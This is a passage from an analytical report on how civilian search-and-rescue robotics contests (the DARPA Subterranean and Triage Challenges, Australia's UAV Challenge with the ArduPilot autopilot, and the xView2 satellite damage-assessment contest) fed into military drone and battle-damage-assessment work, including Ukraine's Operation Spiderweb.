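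The robots also had to send their results out. Explorer's ground vehicles carried 24 radio relays in all and dropped them automatically, based on signal strength and line of sight. CSIRO's robots all used the same mapping system, so each could merge the others' scans into its own map. The software avoided sending nearly identical scans when a robot was barely moving. Coordinated Robotics, a self-funded team with four months to prepare for the urban round, relied mostly on remote control. Its operator drove one robot until the video link was about to fail, backed it up a little to serve as a relay, and then drove the next one past it. This worked, but only one robot could move at a time.

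Even the more autonomous teams relied on a person's judgment. CSIRO's operator could drive a robot directly, give it a destination, direct it to an area or let it explore on its own. The operator also reviewed the robots' detections before reporting them to DARPA. According to the contest organizers' analysis, summarized by Kottege and colleagues, the operators gave useful high-level direction but were also the "weak link", because one person could handle only so much information.

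### From mine rescue to combat

Soldiers have the same problem in buildings and tunnels, where walls and rock weaken radio signals and block GPS. An enemy can create similar conditions in the open by jamming both. A robot that can map a mine without outside help can in principle do the same in a basement full of fighters, so soldiers can study the map before they go in.

An army would still have to change these systems a good deal before using them in combat. The only moving obstacles in the contest were staged, such as further cave-ins, and nobody was trying to find or deceive the robots. An enemy with the right sensors could also detect the lidar's pulses and the relays' radio signals. DARPA's 5-meter limit on location error may be good enough for sending rescuers to a survivor, but in combat inside an apartment building, an error that size can put a person in the wrong room or on the wrong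 side of a wall.

Robots that armies already own may need new hardware as well as new software to drive autonomously. CSIRO's tracked robots were designed for remote control, and autonomous driving burned out their motors. In one case, a track caught on a hook in concrete. In others, a track lost its grip and spun repeatedly while the software tried to free the robot. The engineers fitted stronger motors and better motor controllers, and they write that other robots designed for remote control have needed similar changes.

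### Field AI and the other companies

The best-documented company to emerge from this research is Field AI, which DARPA says spun out of work it funded at JPL. DARPA credits RACER, its off-road driving program, but the company's founder, Ali Agha, had also led the CoSTAR team in the Subterranean Challenge. CoSTAR's software, NeBula, treated the robot's position and the map as uncertain and planned routes that allowed for possible errors in either. RACER's software also accounts for uncertainty when driving, but this similarity in approach does not establish that the two share code.

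DARPA, like the company itself, traces Field AI's origin to JPL, though DARPA had an interest in the story because it was presenting the company as one of its successes. DARPA names no military customer for Field AI and does not specify which software the company took from JPL. Its account is therefore evidence that people and research moved into a company that could supply armed forces, but it can't be used to calculate any lag before a military trial or purchase.

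Other companies were already members of the teams. Emesent, an Australian startup according to Riley's *Tiebreaker*, supplied the drones that CSIRO's tracked robots carried into the course. Flyability, a drone maker, belonged to CERBERUS. A sale of either company's drones to an army would count as a transfer from the contest only if the drones used something developed for the contest. The same test applies to Sierra Nevada Corporation and Scientific Systems Company. Their engineers were well placed to carry lessons into defense work, but team membership alone does not show that any product resulted.

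Much of the technology used in the Subterranean Challenge predated the contest. A robot called Groundhog was exploring mines autonomously by 2006, and several teams in the challenge built on free mapping software. The most successful teams used reliable commercial robots, and five of the eight finalists used Boston Dynamics' Spot. An army could have obtained many of these components without a contest.

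Combining them was harder. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (Schneider and Wildermuth, 2016) describes the most advanced mode of autonomy as a robot searching a whole area and returning a map with every object marked. At the time, only experimental systems had such autonomy, and the rescue robots in use were remotely controlled or semi-autonomous. Five years later, the leading finalists' teams of robots did much of this on a course they had never seen, although a person still helped. Tranzatto and colleagues note that most earlier underground work had tackled only one or a few of the difficulties, whereas the contest forced teams to deal with all of them together. That probably brought dependable systems forward by a few years. But armies would probably still have gained the capability without the contest, because DARPA could have hired many of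 the same laboratories directly, as with the self-driving races.

### The Triage Challenge

DARPA's next rescue contest, the Triage Challenge, kept the search for people and added triage, the sorting of casualties by who needs treatment first. Drones and ground robots examine casualties from a distance for signs of injury and pass the results to human medics. In a parallel data competition, teams use hospital trauma records to predict which patients will need a life-saving procedure. The official rules from DARPA (2026) cover disasters with many casualties in "both civilian and military settings".

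The scenarios changed from war to disaster during the contest, but the machines' job stayed largely the same. The 2024 courses simulated a crash site, a convoy ambush and a battlefield, according to DARPA (2024). The 2025 courses simulated the crash of a C-130 military transport and an ambush at night. The final, held in November 2026 at the Disaster City training site in Texas, simulated the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, others slumped in cars or wandering and asking for help.

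DARPA also demanded more autonomy each year. It did not require any in 2024, preferred it in 2025 and required it in 2026, when it doubled the number of machines a team could use to ten, according to a program summary from DARPA (2026). The 2026 final began with separate tests of finding casualties, assessing them quickly, identifying their injuries and measuring their heart and breathing rates. Teams that passed at full autonomy could then work alongside medics. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* sets out how judges scored this joint exercise:

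| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Casualties found quickly and accurately by machines | 25% |
| Casualties given a quick and accurate first assessment by machines | 25% |
| Severely injured casualties treated before they die | 20% |
| Correct priorities for evacuation | 15% |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

A team earned 15 extra points if its machines operated autonomously for at least 60% of the exercise. With that bonus, a team that scored 70 out of 100 on every measure would tie with a team that averaged 85 but mostly steered its machines by hand.

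RoboScout, a DARPA-funded team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. The scores in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* put it third in 2024 and second in 2025, behind DART both times. In the final, DART won three of the four separate tests and RoboScout won only the vital signs test. But the grand prize went to the team that saved the most simulated lives together with the medics, so the machines that performed best alone were not the ones that helped the medics most. DART came second and won $500,000. In the data competition, the Disruptors team won $1 million.

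DARPA says the winners' technology will save lives "on and off the battlefield". DARPA funded the contest for both military and civilian purposes from the start, so there was no separate civilian program for the military to borrow from. A less welcome overlap is that the first test in the final rewarded machines for locating people quickly and penalized false alarms, and an army looking for hidden fighters would want much the same thing. But none of the four tests required machines to distinguish fighters from civilians, and the injury assessments would be of little use in choosing targets.

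In May 2026, six months before the contest's final, DARPA began looking for a more directly military successor. It sought small "medicbots" that could link up to drag wounded soldiers to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*).

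## Search-and-rescue drone contests and open-source autopilots

Australia's UAV Challenge is a clearer case of a civilian program than the self-driving races and later rescue contests, which DARPA funded. CSIRO, the national science agency whose robots later tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, and the Queensland University of Technology conceived the contest in 2005 and first held it in 2007. Contestants, mostly hobbyists and students, had to find a lost hiker from the air and bring him water. Many of them used and improved a free autopilot called ArduPilot, which Ukraine's security service used in June 2025 to attack Russian bombers.

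Some of the money came from sponsors with military ties. The UAV Challenge website lists Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation among the 2014 sponsors, along with a software company, a power company and the aviation regulator. But two civilian institutions designed and ran the event, and the goal stated in its rules was to show what drones could do in civilian work.

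### Finding Outback Joe

The contest organizers offered A$50,000 to a team that could rescue Outback Joe, a mannequin representing a hiker. They dressed it in jeans, a high-visibility shirt and a bush hat, and left it on farmland a few kilometers from Kingaroy airport in Queensland.

UAV Challenge's *Search and Rescue Challenge* (2014) sets out the final version of the rules. An aircraft had 60 minutes to fly out, find Joe, drop at least half a liter of water near him and return. A team could make the drop only after giving the judges a position within 100 meters of Joe, and it had three tries. The aircraft had to follow waypoints on its own after leaving the airfield. It also had to respond without a pilot's help if it lost its radio link or GPS, if its autopilot froze, or if it left the contest area. In the last case, it had to crash itself to protect people outside. Teams could not enter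 a complete off-the-shelf drone, and they had to document at least five hours of autonomous flight beforehand.

The task took eight years to complete, and no team launched an aircraft in the first two. In 2010 a team from the University of North Dakota found Joe but accidentally dropped its bottle too early, according to CSIRO's *Flying robots on the up and up*. Seventy teams entered the 2012 contest, and four got as far as flying the mission.

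One of the four was CanberraUAV, a group of nine amateurs. A small computer on their plane searched the camera images for something blue and about the size of a pair of jeans, then checked for yellow or orange next to it. In a podcast interview in *UAV finds (and nearly saves) Outback Joe* (Gartner, 2012), the contest's co-founder Jonathan Roberts said the aircraft "automatically" found the mannequin, which the organizers believed was a first for a non-military drone. In the team's own account (CanberraUAV, 2012), people played a larger part. The software picked out candidates and sent back small pictures, and the operators dismissed several false alarms before they recognized the mannequin.

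By then the plane had lost the bottle it was meant to drop. About eight minutes into the flight, the wind had pulled the bottle's parachute out of its holder. The bottle fell off and the cord wrapped around the motor shaft, slowing the plane. The team kept searching in parallel strips that overlapped by half so that the camera would pass over every spot twice. The camera still missed Joe on the first pass because he was near the end of a strip and the plane had not yet settled back onto its line after turning.

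The team found Joe after 31 minutes, but the judges mistakenly rejected all three positions it gave for being more than 150 meters off. They had set their GPS receiver to an older Australian map reference, and the positions were actually 6.6, 4.4 and 3.2 meters from Joe. The organizers corrected the mistake and gave the team A$10,000, but not the main prize, because it had delivered no water.

In 2014 CanberraUAV searched from 100 meters up, with strips that overlapped by 60%. Each strip then covers only 40% new ground, so a search takes

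1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

times as long as one with no overlap, but the camera sees each spot two and a half times on average. The plane found Joe in about 20 minutes. It flew a pattern above him to measure the wind, as The Conversation (2014) describes, and dropped a bottle that landed 2.6 meters away. Three other teams also completed the mission that week. The distances and times below are from the results published by UAV Challenge (2014), and the autopilots are those named by CanberraUAV (2014).

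| Place | Team | Autopilot | Bottle's distance from Joe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CanberraUAV, Australia | ArduPilot | 2.6 m | 41 min |
| 2 | Robota, United States | Goose | 44.0 m | 50 min |
| 3 | SFWA, Australia | Built from scratch | 23.6 m | 50 min |
| 4 | Team Thunder, Australia | ArduPilot | 68.0 m | 34 min |

Robota had no software to look for Joe, so three people watched live video on three screens until one of them saw him. Team Thunder built its search system partly on image-recognition code that CanberraUAV had published.

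### How an autopilot works

An autopilot has to estimate the aircraft's position, speed, and attitude, meaning its tilt and heading. No single sensor can measure all of these. Gyroscopes and accelerometers react quickly, but their errors build up over time. GPS readings don't build up errors in the same way, but they are coarser and less frequent, and an ordinary receiver can't detect which way a parked plane is facing. A barometer adds height, a compass adds heading, and a tube facing into the airflow adds airspeed.

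Since 2014 ArduPilot has been able to combine these readings with an extended Kalman filter, a program that predicts the aircraft's state from its motion sensors and corrects the prediction whenever a new measurement arrives. For a single quantity such as height, the correction is

new estimate = p + (P ÷ (P + R)) × (m − p),

where p is the prediction, m is the measurement, and P and R are the squares of their typical errors. Suppose the filter predicts a height of 100 meters with a typical error of 2 meters, and GPS gives 106 meters with a typical error of 4. Then P is 4 and R is 16, so the filter moves a fifth of the way toward the GPS reading, to 101.2 meters. If GPS gave 140 meters instead, the gap would be about nine times what the two errors normally produce together, and the filter would ignore the reading.

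CanberraUAV needed this protection on its winning flight. A badly calibrated compass made the plane veer left on takeoff, nearly scrape a wing, and pass close to the organizers' tents. Once the plane was in the air, the filter detected that the compass readings didn't match the other sensors and stopped using them.

The autopilot keeps the aircraft steady by comparing the attitude it wants with its estimate. If the difference is e, it moves the control surfaces or changes the motor speeds by

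K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt),

where the three K's are settings that suit the particular aircraft. The first term pushes back harder when the error is larger. The second builds up against a constant disturbance, such as an unbalanced load, and the third damps the movement so that the aircraft doesn't overshoot.

To follow a route, the autopilot converts each leg between waypoints into a heading, speed and height for these same control loops to hold. In a crosswind w, a plane with airspeed v has to point away from its direction of travel by an angle c, where

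sin c = w ÷ v.

During the 2012 contest, CanberraUAV's plane was flying at about 85 kilometers an hour and pointing some 30 degrees off its track. That implies a crosswind of about 42 kilometers an hour, which is consistent with the autopilot's estimate of gusts of around 50 kilometers an hour.

An autopilot can do all of this without interpreting anything on the ground. On CanberraUAV's planes, a computer separate from the autopilot looked for Joe, and people made the final identification.

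### What the contest added to ArduPilot

ArduPilot began independently of the UAV Challenge. Its official history starts in May 2007, when Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, founded a website for amateur drone builders. Jordi Muñoz, whom he met through the site, wrote the early code. Anderson (2008) announced in *ArduPilot code now in beta!* that the software could follow waypoints and return to its launch point. By early 2010 it could also react to a lost remote-control signal.

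The contest's most important contribution to ArduPilot was perhaps Andrew Tridgell, an experienced open-source programmer. According to Computerworld's *The Aussie open source effort*, he met some people in Canberra in 2010 who wanted to enter the contest, looked for a free autopilot and found ArduPilot. By February 2012 he was leading development of the version for planes, and he brought teammates into the project. By 2018 Australians were doing more than half of the development, and ArduPilot was flying more than a million aircraft.

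The contest's rules led directly to new responses to faults. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* explains that the normal failsafe is meant to save the aircraft by flying it home, whereas in the contest it mattered more to keep the aircraft inside a safe area. Under the recommended settings for 2014, a plane that lost contact with its ground station for ten seconds flew to a holding point, circled for two minutes and returned to the airfield. After three seconds without GPS, it circled for 30 seconds and then headed back. If it crossed the boundary, it cut its engine and turned its control surfaces as far as they would go, which put it into a spin. In 2012 a pilot from Muroc, a favored team that had put in two years of work, strayed over the virtual fence during a test flight, and the plane dived into the ground.

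ArduPilot's support for vertical takeoff in planes came from the 2016 contest. The organizers moved Joe to a farm cut off by floods and asked teams to land near him, collect a blood sample and fly it back, a round trip of up to 60 kilometers. The farm had no runway, and trees surrounded the landing area. CanberraUAV added eight upward-facing propellers to an ordinary plane so that it could land like a helicopter but cruise on its wings. ArduPilot had no code for such an aircraft (CanberraUAV, 2016), so the team wrote it and published it while still testing it. Eight of the ten teams that competed used ArduPilot. Only CanberraUAV brought back the blood sample, but it lost its claim to the main prize when its second aircraft, a helicopter relaying radio signals, crashed.

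For 2018 the organizers added an optional task of avoiding other air traffic. UAV Challenge's *Dynamic No Fly Zone Technical Info* describes a server that broadcast the positions, headings and speeds of simulated aircraft, which competitors' aircraft had to avoid. ArduPilot's version for multirotors had included object avoidance since 2016, but a contributor to the project's forum thread *UAV Challenge* listed moving no-fly zones among the missing features. CanberraUAV (2018) considers the resulting system "easily the biggest advance" in ArduPilot to come out of that year's contest. Its plane avoided everything the server sent, though none of the eleven teams completed the main mission. Of the contest's additions, the avoidance task also had the closest military connection, since CSIRO's *2018 UAV Challenge* (2018) lists it under the name of the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian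 defense department's research arm.

Other improvements are harder to attribute to the contest because almost anyone flying a drone would have wanted them, though the contest did give the developers a deadline. In 2013 and early 2014, Tridgell and another developer, Paul Riseborough, worked on better route following, coordinated control of speed and height, and the Kalman filter. CanberraUAV credits this work with helping its 2014 plane follow its search lines much better than its 2012 plane did.

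The UAV Challenge also led to a new radio modem, the RFD900. According to CSIRO, the Brisbane company RFDesign developed it for the contest because nothing on the market met the requirements, and has since sold its products around the world. Every team that flew in 2014 used an RFD900. At more than 6 kilometers, CanberraUAV still had about 40 decibels of signal to spare. In open air, where a signal weakens with the square of the distance, that margin would allow a hundredfold increase in range. Hills and the horizon, however, would have cut off the signal long before it became too weak.

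### From rescue planes to Operation Spiderweb

ArduPilot's license lets anyone use it for any purpose, although its developers' code of conduct opposes weaponizing it. Righetti and Boulanin report that for almost a decade, Islamic State and similar groups have used commercial drones with other open programs such as QGround, which plans and monitors flights from the ground.

Armed forces have also had ArduPilot for a long time. The US Naval Postgraduate School, which educates military officers, hosts a copy whose introduction describes ArduPilot as part of Dronecode, an industry foundation that was formed in October 2014 and voted to remove ArduPilot in September 2016. The school's copy therefore probably dates from within about two years of CanberraUAV's win. It is evidence of research interest at most, since it does not show what the school did with the code. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web*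 reports that in Ukraine, Russian forces found traces of ArduPilot in a large captured drone in February 2025.

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) carried out Operation Spiderweb, sending small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases to attack bombers on the ground. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) gives the official Ukrainian figures of 117 drones and 18 months of planning. The released footage shows ArduPilot's mission-planning software on the operators' screens.

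Ukraine claimed to have struck 41 aircraft, but outside estimates are much lower. *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025), written five days after the attack, says independent analysts had identified only about a dozen. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives the US estimate as about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed. Janes compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, 2 damaged and 8 possibly damaged. CEPA, a Washington think tank, counted at least 22 destroyed or damaged. Janes' three categories also add up to 22, so CEPA's total may include aircraft that Janes considered only possibly damaged.

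Jason Short, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote after the attack that it had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, and added, "I just wanted to make flying robots." His figure was far too high. Janes counts 11 bombers among the aircraft destroyed, and Weaver estimates that Russia had about 100 of those two types before the attack. That makes the loss about 11%, or 19% including every damaged and possibly damaged bomber.

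Footage of the raid suggests that people performed most of the critical tasks. Janes concludes that the drones could fly to set waypoints by themselves and that operators then probably steered them to particular aircraft. Weaver points out that the drones in the longer videos flew at about 10 meters a second, although their frames could reach 40. A person flying over a connection with a noticeable delay would go that slowly. The operators also spaced out the launches, which autonomous drones would not have needed. Some early commentary nevertheless treated the raid as an example of AI warfare, and the Council on Foreign Relations saw it as proof of an era that combines AI and autonomous weapons with precision guidance.

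The SBU described a partial exception, saying that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a preplanned route to a designated target, where their warheads went off automatically. CEPA found no direct evidence that image-recognition software had guided any drone's final approach. The SBU was in a position to know, but it also had an incentive to make the operation sound advanced. Even if its statement is accurate, people had chosen both the route and the target in advance, so the autonomy was mainly in navigation, as it was for CanberraUAV. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports a similar pattern in Ukraine's drones more generally, where AI helps to recognize and track targets but rarely finds, selects and attacks one by itself.

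The raid came about ten years and eight months after CanberraUAV's win, but the contest's best-documented additions to ArduPilot probably played little part in it. The drones were small multirotors, so they had no use for the code that lets planes take off vertically, and they would not have needed to avoid simulated air traffic or crash themselves at a boundary. They needed stable flight and waypoints, which ArduPilot had before Tridgell joined. The Kalman filter may have helped, as may years of bug fixes by people who had come to the project through the contest, but nobody can say how much difference these made.

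### PX4, Betaflight and ROS

Other open-source projects reached armed forces without the help of a rescue contest. Lorenz Meier began PX4, ArduPilot's main rival, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. According to Dronecode, he worked with 3D Robotics, the company Anderson and Muñoz had founded, to produce the Pixhawk, a circuit board that can run either autopilot. CanberraUAV used a Pixhawk in 2014, and a Swiss team flew PX4 in the same contest. PX4 and ArduPilot split partly over licensing. A company that sells a product containing modified ArduPilot code has to make its changes available to the buyers, whereas PX4's license lets it keep them private. PX4 is therefore the easier choice for a company that has military customers and needs to protect secrets.

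Meier later co-founded Auterion, which sells drone computers and an operating system based on PX4 to companies and armed forces. In July 2025 Auterion announced it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. The kits let a drone keep following a target that its operator has selected, so software flies the last part of the flight. In Operation Spiderweb, people seem to have flown that part. This is a much more direct transfer than ArduPilot's, with a named supplier, a buyer and a price. It came 13 years after the first release of PX4, which originated in a university laboratory and a community of hobbyists.

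Betaflight is a program for hobbyists who race drones or fly stunts. It keeps the drone stable and responsive while a person flies it through a camera. Righetti and Boulanin say Ukrainian makers of attack drones use it widely. Many of the drones that Ukraine has used in the war therefore navigate less autonomously than the plane that searched for Outback Joe in 2012.

ROS passes messages between the programs that run a robot and comes with a large library of ready-made parts, so a laboratory can add someone else's mapping program to its own machine without rewriting either. In 2018 ArduPilot's version for ground vehicles added support for position estimates from ROS. The US Army has openly adopted ROS through its own version, ROS-M, which gives military developers a shared way to build on the civilian code and exchange parts they can't release to the public.

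### What a rescue drone and an attack drone have in common

Rescue and military drones may both have to search a large area for something that covers only a few pixels in an image. CanberraUAV's software found Joe because the team had set it to look for his size and colors, and they could have set it to look for something else just as easily. When the team's plane lost a hatch cover in flight in 2018, the programmers turned off the color scoring they had used for that year's target and set their image-matching software to look for any unusual object the size of the hatch cover. They found the cover close to the location the software gave.

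Both may also need to fly far beyond their operators' sight. In 2016 CanberraUAV controlled its aircraft partly over two mobile phone networks, and according to CEPA, the SBU's pilots controlled their drones over Russian mobile networks. There is no sign that the SBU borrowed the idea from CanberraUAV, and it had little need to, because phone modems are cheap and common.

When the link fails, both drones must detect this and follow a plan stored on board, and much the same code can do this for either. But the contest's planes had to return home, or crash if they left the safe area, while the SBU said its drones continued to their targets. A programmer can adapt this safety feature for military use with a small change to the stored plan.

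Target recognition is harder to adapt for military use. In earlier contests, Joe lay still in the open in bright clothes, and the organizers told the teams what he would be wearing. In 2016 he stood in duller clothes and looked like a small white blob from the air. The software still flagged him, but it also flagged many other objects, so an operator had to choose among them. A false alarm delays a rescue team by a minute or two, but in an attack it may kill the wrong person. An enemy will also try to cause false alarms with camouflage and decoys.

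The contest also imposed checks that most weapons lack. A judge had to approve Joe's position before a team could drop anything, and in 2016 the aircraft had to land at least 30 meters away from him for his safety. Dropping the water bottle is the part of the task most like an attack, since a bomber's crew also has to allow for height, speed and wind. Air forces had worked on that problem since the First World War, so they had little to learn from the contest's bottle drops.

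### What Ukraine could have used instead

Without the UAV Challenge, ArduPilot would still have existed, and its multirotor version would very probably have been good enough for Operation Spiderweb by 2025. If ArduPilot had not existed, the SBU could have used PX4. Two of the four teams that completed the 2014 mission used neither program, and one of them had built its autopilot from scratch. CanberraUAV also concedes that Paparazzi, an older open-source autopilot, had often done things three years before ArduPilot did. The SBU had 18 months to prepare, so choosing another program would probably have caused little or no delay. The contest therefore did almost nothing to make the raid possible sooner.

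The contest made more difference to planes that take off vertically. CanberraUAV wrote ArduPilot's code for them because the 2016 rules required one. These planes don't need a runway, which makes them as useful to soldiers as to a doctor waiting for a blood sample. Any army that flies one on ArduPilot is using code that began with the contest. But others had the idea too, and would probably have written similar code within a few years as small motors and batteries improved.

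Free autopilots together have probably mattered much more than any one contest. Wealthy armed forces were already flying drones in the early 2000s and could pay for their own software. Ukraine had to produce very large numbers of cheap drones quickly, and because PX4, ArduPilot and Betaflight were available, its manufacturers could start without writing their own flight software. Without these autopilots, Ukraine could have bought finished commercial drones, as Islamic State did, but would have had less freedom to change how they flew.

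## Disaster mapping and battle damage assessment

CanberraUAV's software searched photographs of farmland for one mannequin. Similar software can search satellite images of a whole city for damaged buildings, which relief agencies want to locate within a day or two of an earthquake or hurricane. Armies do a closely related task called battle damage assessment, which means judging what an attack destroyed. In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) led the creation of a public dataset, xBD, and ran a contest open to anyone, xView2, to automate damage assessment for disaster relief.

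### How software grades a damaged building

The software starts with two satellite images of the same place, one from before the disaster and one from after. In xBD's images, a pixel is roughly half a meter across, so a house 10 meters square takes up about 400 pixels. A neural network first outlines the buildings in the "before" image, where they are still whole, by giving every pixel a probability of belonging to a building. A second network compares the two images and gives each pixel inside an outline a probability for each of four damage grades. The software can then average these probabilities over the building and choose the most likely grade. If the averages for a house are 10% for no damage, 15% for minor damage, 30% for major damage and 45% for destroyed, the software classifies it as destroyed.

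The networks learn from buildings that people have already graded for damage. In *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), annotators outlined buildings on the "before" images, laid the outlines over the "after" images and graded each building. Satellites rarely photograph a place twice from the same angle, so the team shifted the later images slightly to make the outlines fit. Experts from NASA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the California Air National Guard checked a random sample and found 2–3% of the labels wrong.

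Relief agencies had been using different scales for different disasters, so Gupta's team worked out a common one with them:

| Grade | Signs in the image |
|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No water, burn marks or damage to structure or shingles |
| 1, minor damage | Partly burnt, cracked or missing parts of the roof; water around the building or lava nearby |
| 2, major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed; lava reaching the building, or water or mud all around it |
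| 3, destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, covered by water or mud, or gone |

xBD covers 19 disasters, and its usual description is that it contains 850,736 labeled buildings. The true number seems to be half that. The counts for the four grades, plus 14,011 buildings that nobody could classify, add up to 425,368, which is exactly half of 850,736. Each building therefore appears to count once in the "before" image and again in the "after" image. About three-quarters of the buildings are undamaged.

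### The xView2 contest

DIU offered $150,000 in prizes. Teams could publish their software, give the government rights to use it, or keep it and submit it only for evaluation. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Eye In the Sky*, cash prize winners could also be considered for follow-on defense work. The partners included NASA, FEMA, California's fire service, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the armed forces and intelligence services.

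For each pair of images, contestants had to submit one file that marked the building pixels and another that gave their damage grades, as IBM's *The xView2 AI Challenge* explains. The judges scored both files with a measure called F1, which combines precision P, the share of the software's positive answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

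The total score was

0.3 × B + 0.7 × D,

where B is the F1 score for finding buildings and D is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four grades. Suppose a program scores 0.9 for undamaged buildings, 0.6 for minor damage, 0.7 for major damage and 0.8 for destroyed buildings. Then

D = 4 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.8) ≈ 0.73.

If its building score is 0.86, the total is

0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.73 ≈ 0.77.

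The ordinary average of the four grades would be 0.75. The difference is small here, but the harmonic mean falls to zero if a program fails completely on any one grade. With an ordinary average, a program could have ignored minor damage, kept the other three scores above, and still received 0.6 for D. Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues used the same weights in later experiments in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*. One of their programs scored 0.648 for finding buildings in images of the 2017 Mexico City earthquake but detected none of the damage, so D was zero and its total was 0.3 × 0.648, or 0.194.

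The best xView2 entries scored about 0.8. *3rd place solution for xView2 Damage Assessment Challenge* (Khvedchenya, 2020) reports 0.805 on the hidden test images, so the two entries ahead of it must have scored at least that. Other researchers later reran the five winning programs and got total scores from 0.73 to 0.81.

These scores count pixels, so a warehouse 100 meters square matters as much as a hundred houses. They also don't penalize a program for merging a row of destroyed houses into one large patch, although a relief agency may want to know how many families have lost their homes. *xFBD* (Melamed, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) rescored the winners building by building, which gave F1 scores of only 0.33 to 0.40 for destroyed buildings.

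### Fires, hurricanes and the Joint AI Center

DIU's team combined the first-place program, which was the most accurate, with the fifth-place one, which was the fastest. Making the contest code usable took eight months of engineering, according to AFCEA's *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence*. The contest ended in January 2020, and by the end of that year the prototype had supplied preliminary damage assessments for at least five California wildfires and for Hurricanes Laura, Delta and Zeta. This was the use DIU had announced. Disasters have also struck the Pentagon's own bases. Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in 2018, and floods covered a third of Offutt Air Force Base the next year.

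Military image analysis was already moving into disaster work. The Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon founded in 2018, made disaster relief one of its first projects and worked on software to map the edges of wildfires and floods from the air. The center's first director had run Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video with AI. The NGA helped obtain satellite images of eight of the disasters in xBD and supplied new images during the 2020 fires. Defense organizations had therefore contributed money, images and people to xView2 before anyone could adapt it for war.

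### Disasters the software has not met before

The scores in DIU's contest made the programs look better than they would be in a new emergency. The organizers split the images at random, so the test images came from the same ten disasters as many of the training images. A program could gain points, for example, by learning what roofs look like in one Indonesian city.

Dietrich and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that Hafner and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the test disasters are left out of training. They used free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, in which a pixel covers 10 meters, and merged the three grades of damage into one. The program that did best on familiar disasters scored 0.80 on those and 0.66 on unfamiliar ones. A simpler program's score fell only from 0.76 to 0.71, probably because it had learned fewer details peculiar to the training disasters.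 The simpler program scored 0.75 on an unfamiliar wildfire, which leaves large burnt areas, but only 0.34 on an unfamiliar tsunami. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reports that the xView2 winner, when retrained without the test disasters, failed badly on two of the four grades, even with xBD's own, much sharper images.

The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge showed the gap clearly. Contestants had to outline each building and grade its damage using an ordinary image from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. Radar works at night and through cloud or smoke. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 0.513 on familiar disasters and 0.182 on two new ones, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The team that led on familiar disasters scored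 0.069 on the new ones. These scores use a much stricter measure than xView2's, so only the size of the drop is comparable, and two test disasters are too few to measure it precisely.

The winning BRIGHT team gained most of its lead by adapting to the new disasters. Its software identified the type of scene, adjusted its thresholds to suit, and retrained itself on its most confident predictions. These steps, along with combining several models, raised the team's score from 0.110 to 0.182. Relief teams can go further by labeling some of the new images themselves. *HASTE* (2026) describes a response to the 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in which people worked with software to train a model for that one event. The model reached a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.83 in under two hours per scene. But experts still produce most emergency damage maps by examining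 images themselves, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026).

### From a literature search to a contract

In October 2022 a Pentagon information center answered a request about research on detecting battle damage in satellite images. The unnamed requester wanted to develop tools to automate the assessment of damaged buildings. In the reply, *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, Knight (2022) listed xView2 among several natural-disaster projects and wrote that some of the techniques "may be translated to detecting battle damage".

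Knight's report is evidence that someone with access to the center was interested, but not that anyone used xView2 for war. The center limits such free searches to four hours. Knight found so little on war damage that one of the two projects in that section was a Google study of the 2010 Haiti earthquake.

The Air Force had already gone further in March 2021, when its research laboratory awarded $1.5 million to Kitware, a software company in New York State, under contract FA8750-21-C-1514. The award notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the contract's full title as "Artificial Intelligence - Battle Damage Assessment". Melamed and colleagues, who work at Kitware and the Air Force laboratory, acknowledge funding from the same contract in their December 2022 paper. They used xBD's images and a rebuilt version of xView2's fourth-place program, and gave disaster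 relief as the only purpose.

This is a documented transfer of data and software from xView2 into military research. The study was published less than three years after the contest ended. The Air Force awarded the contract only 14 months after the contest, but the notice does not mention xView2, so the contest may not have influenced the award.

In April 2025 the NGA asked companies for software to detect damage from "human conflict or natural disasters". HigherGov's *Capabilities for the Detection or Classification of Physical Damage using Remote Sensing* reproduces the request, which lists both disaster relief and military commanders as beneficiaries. Software that graded damage on several levels had to follow standard scales, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method for combat assessment. The NGA assumed a person would review the results. It required companies to protect the finished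 software from theft, even though they could build it from open data and code.

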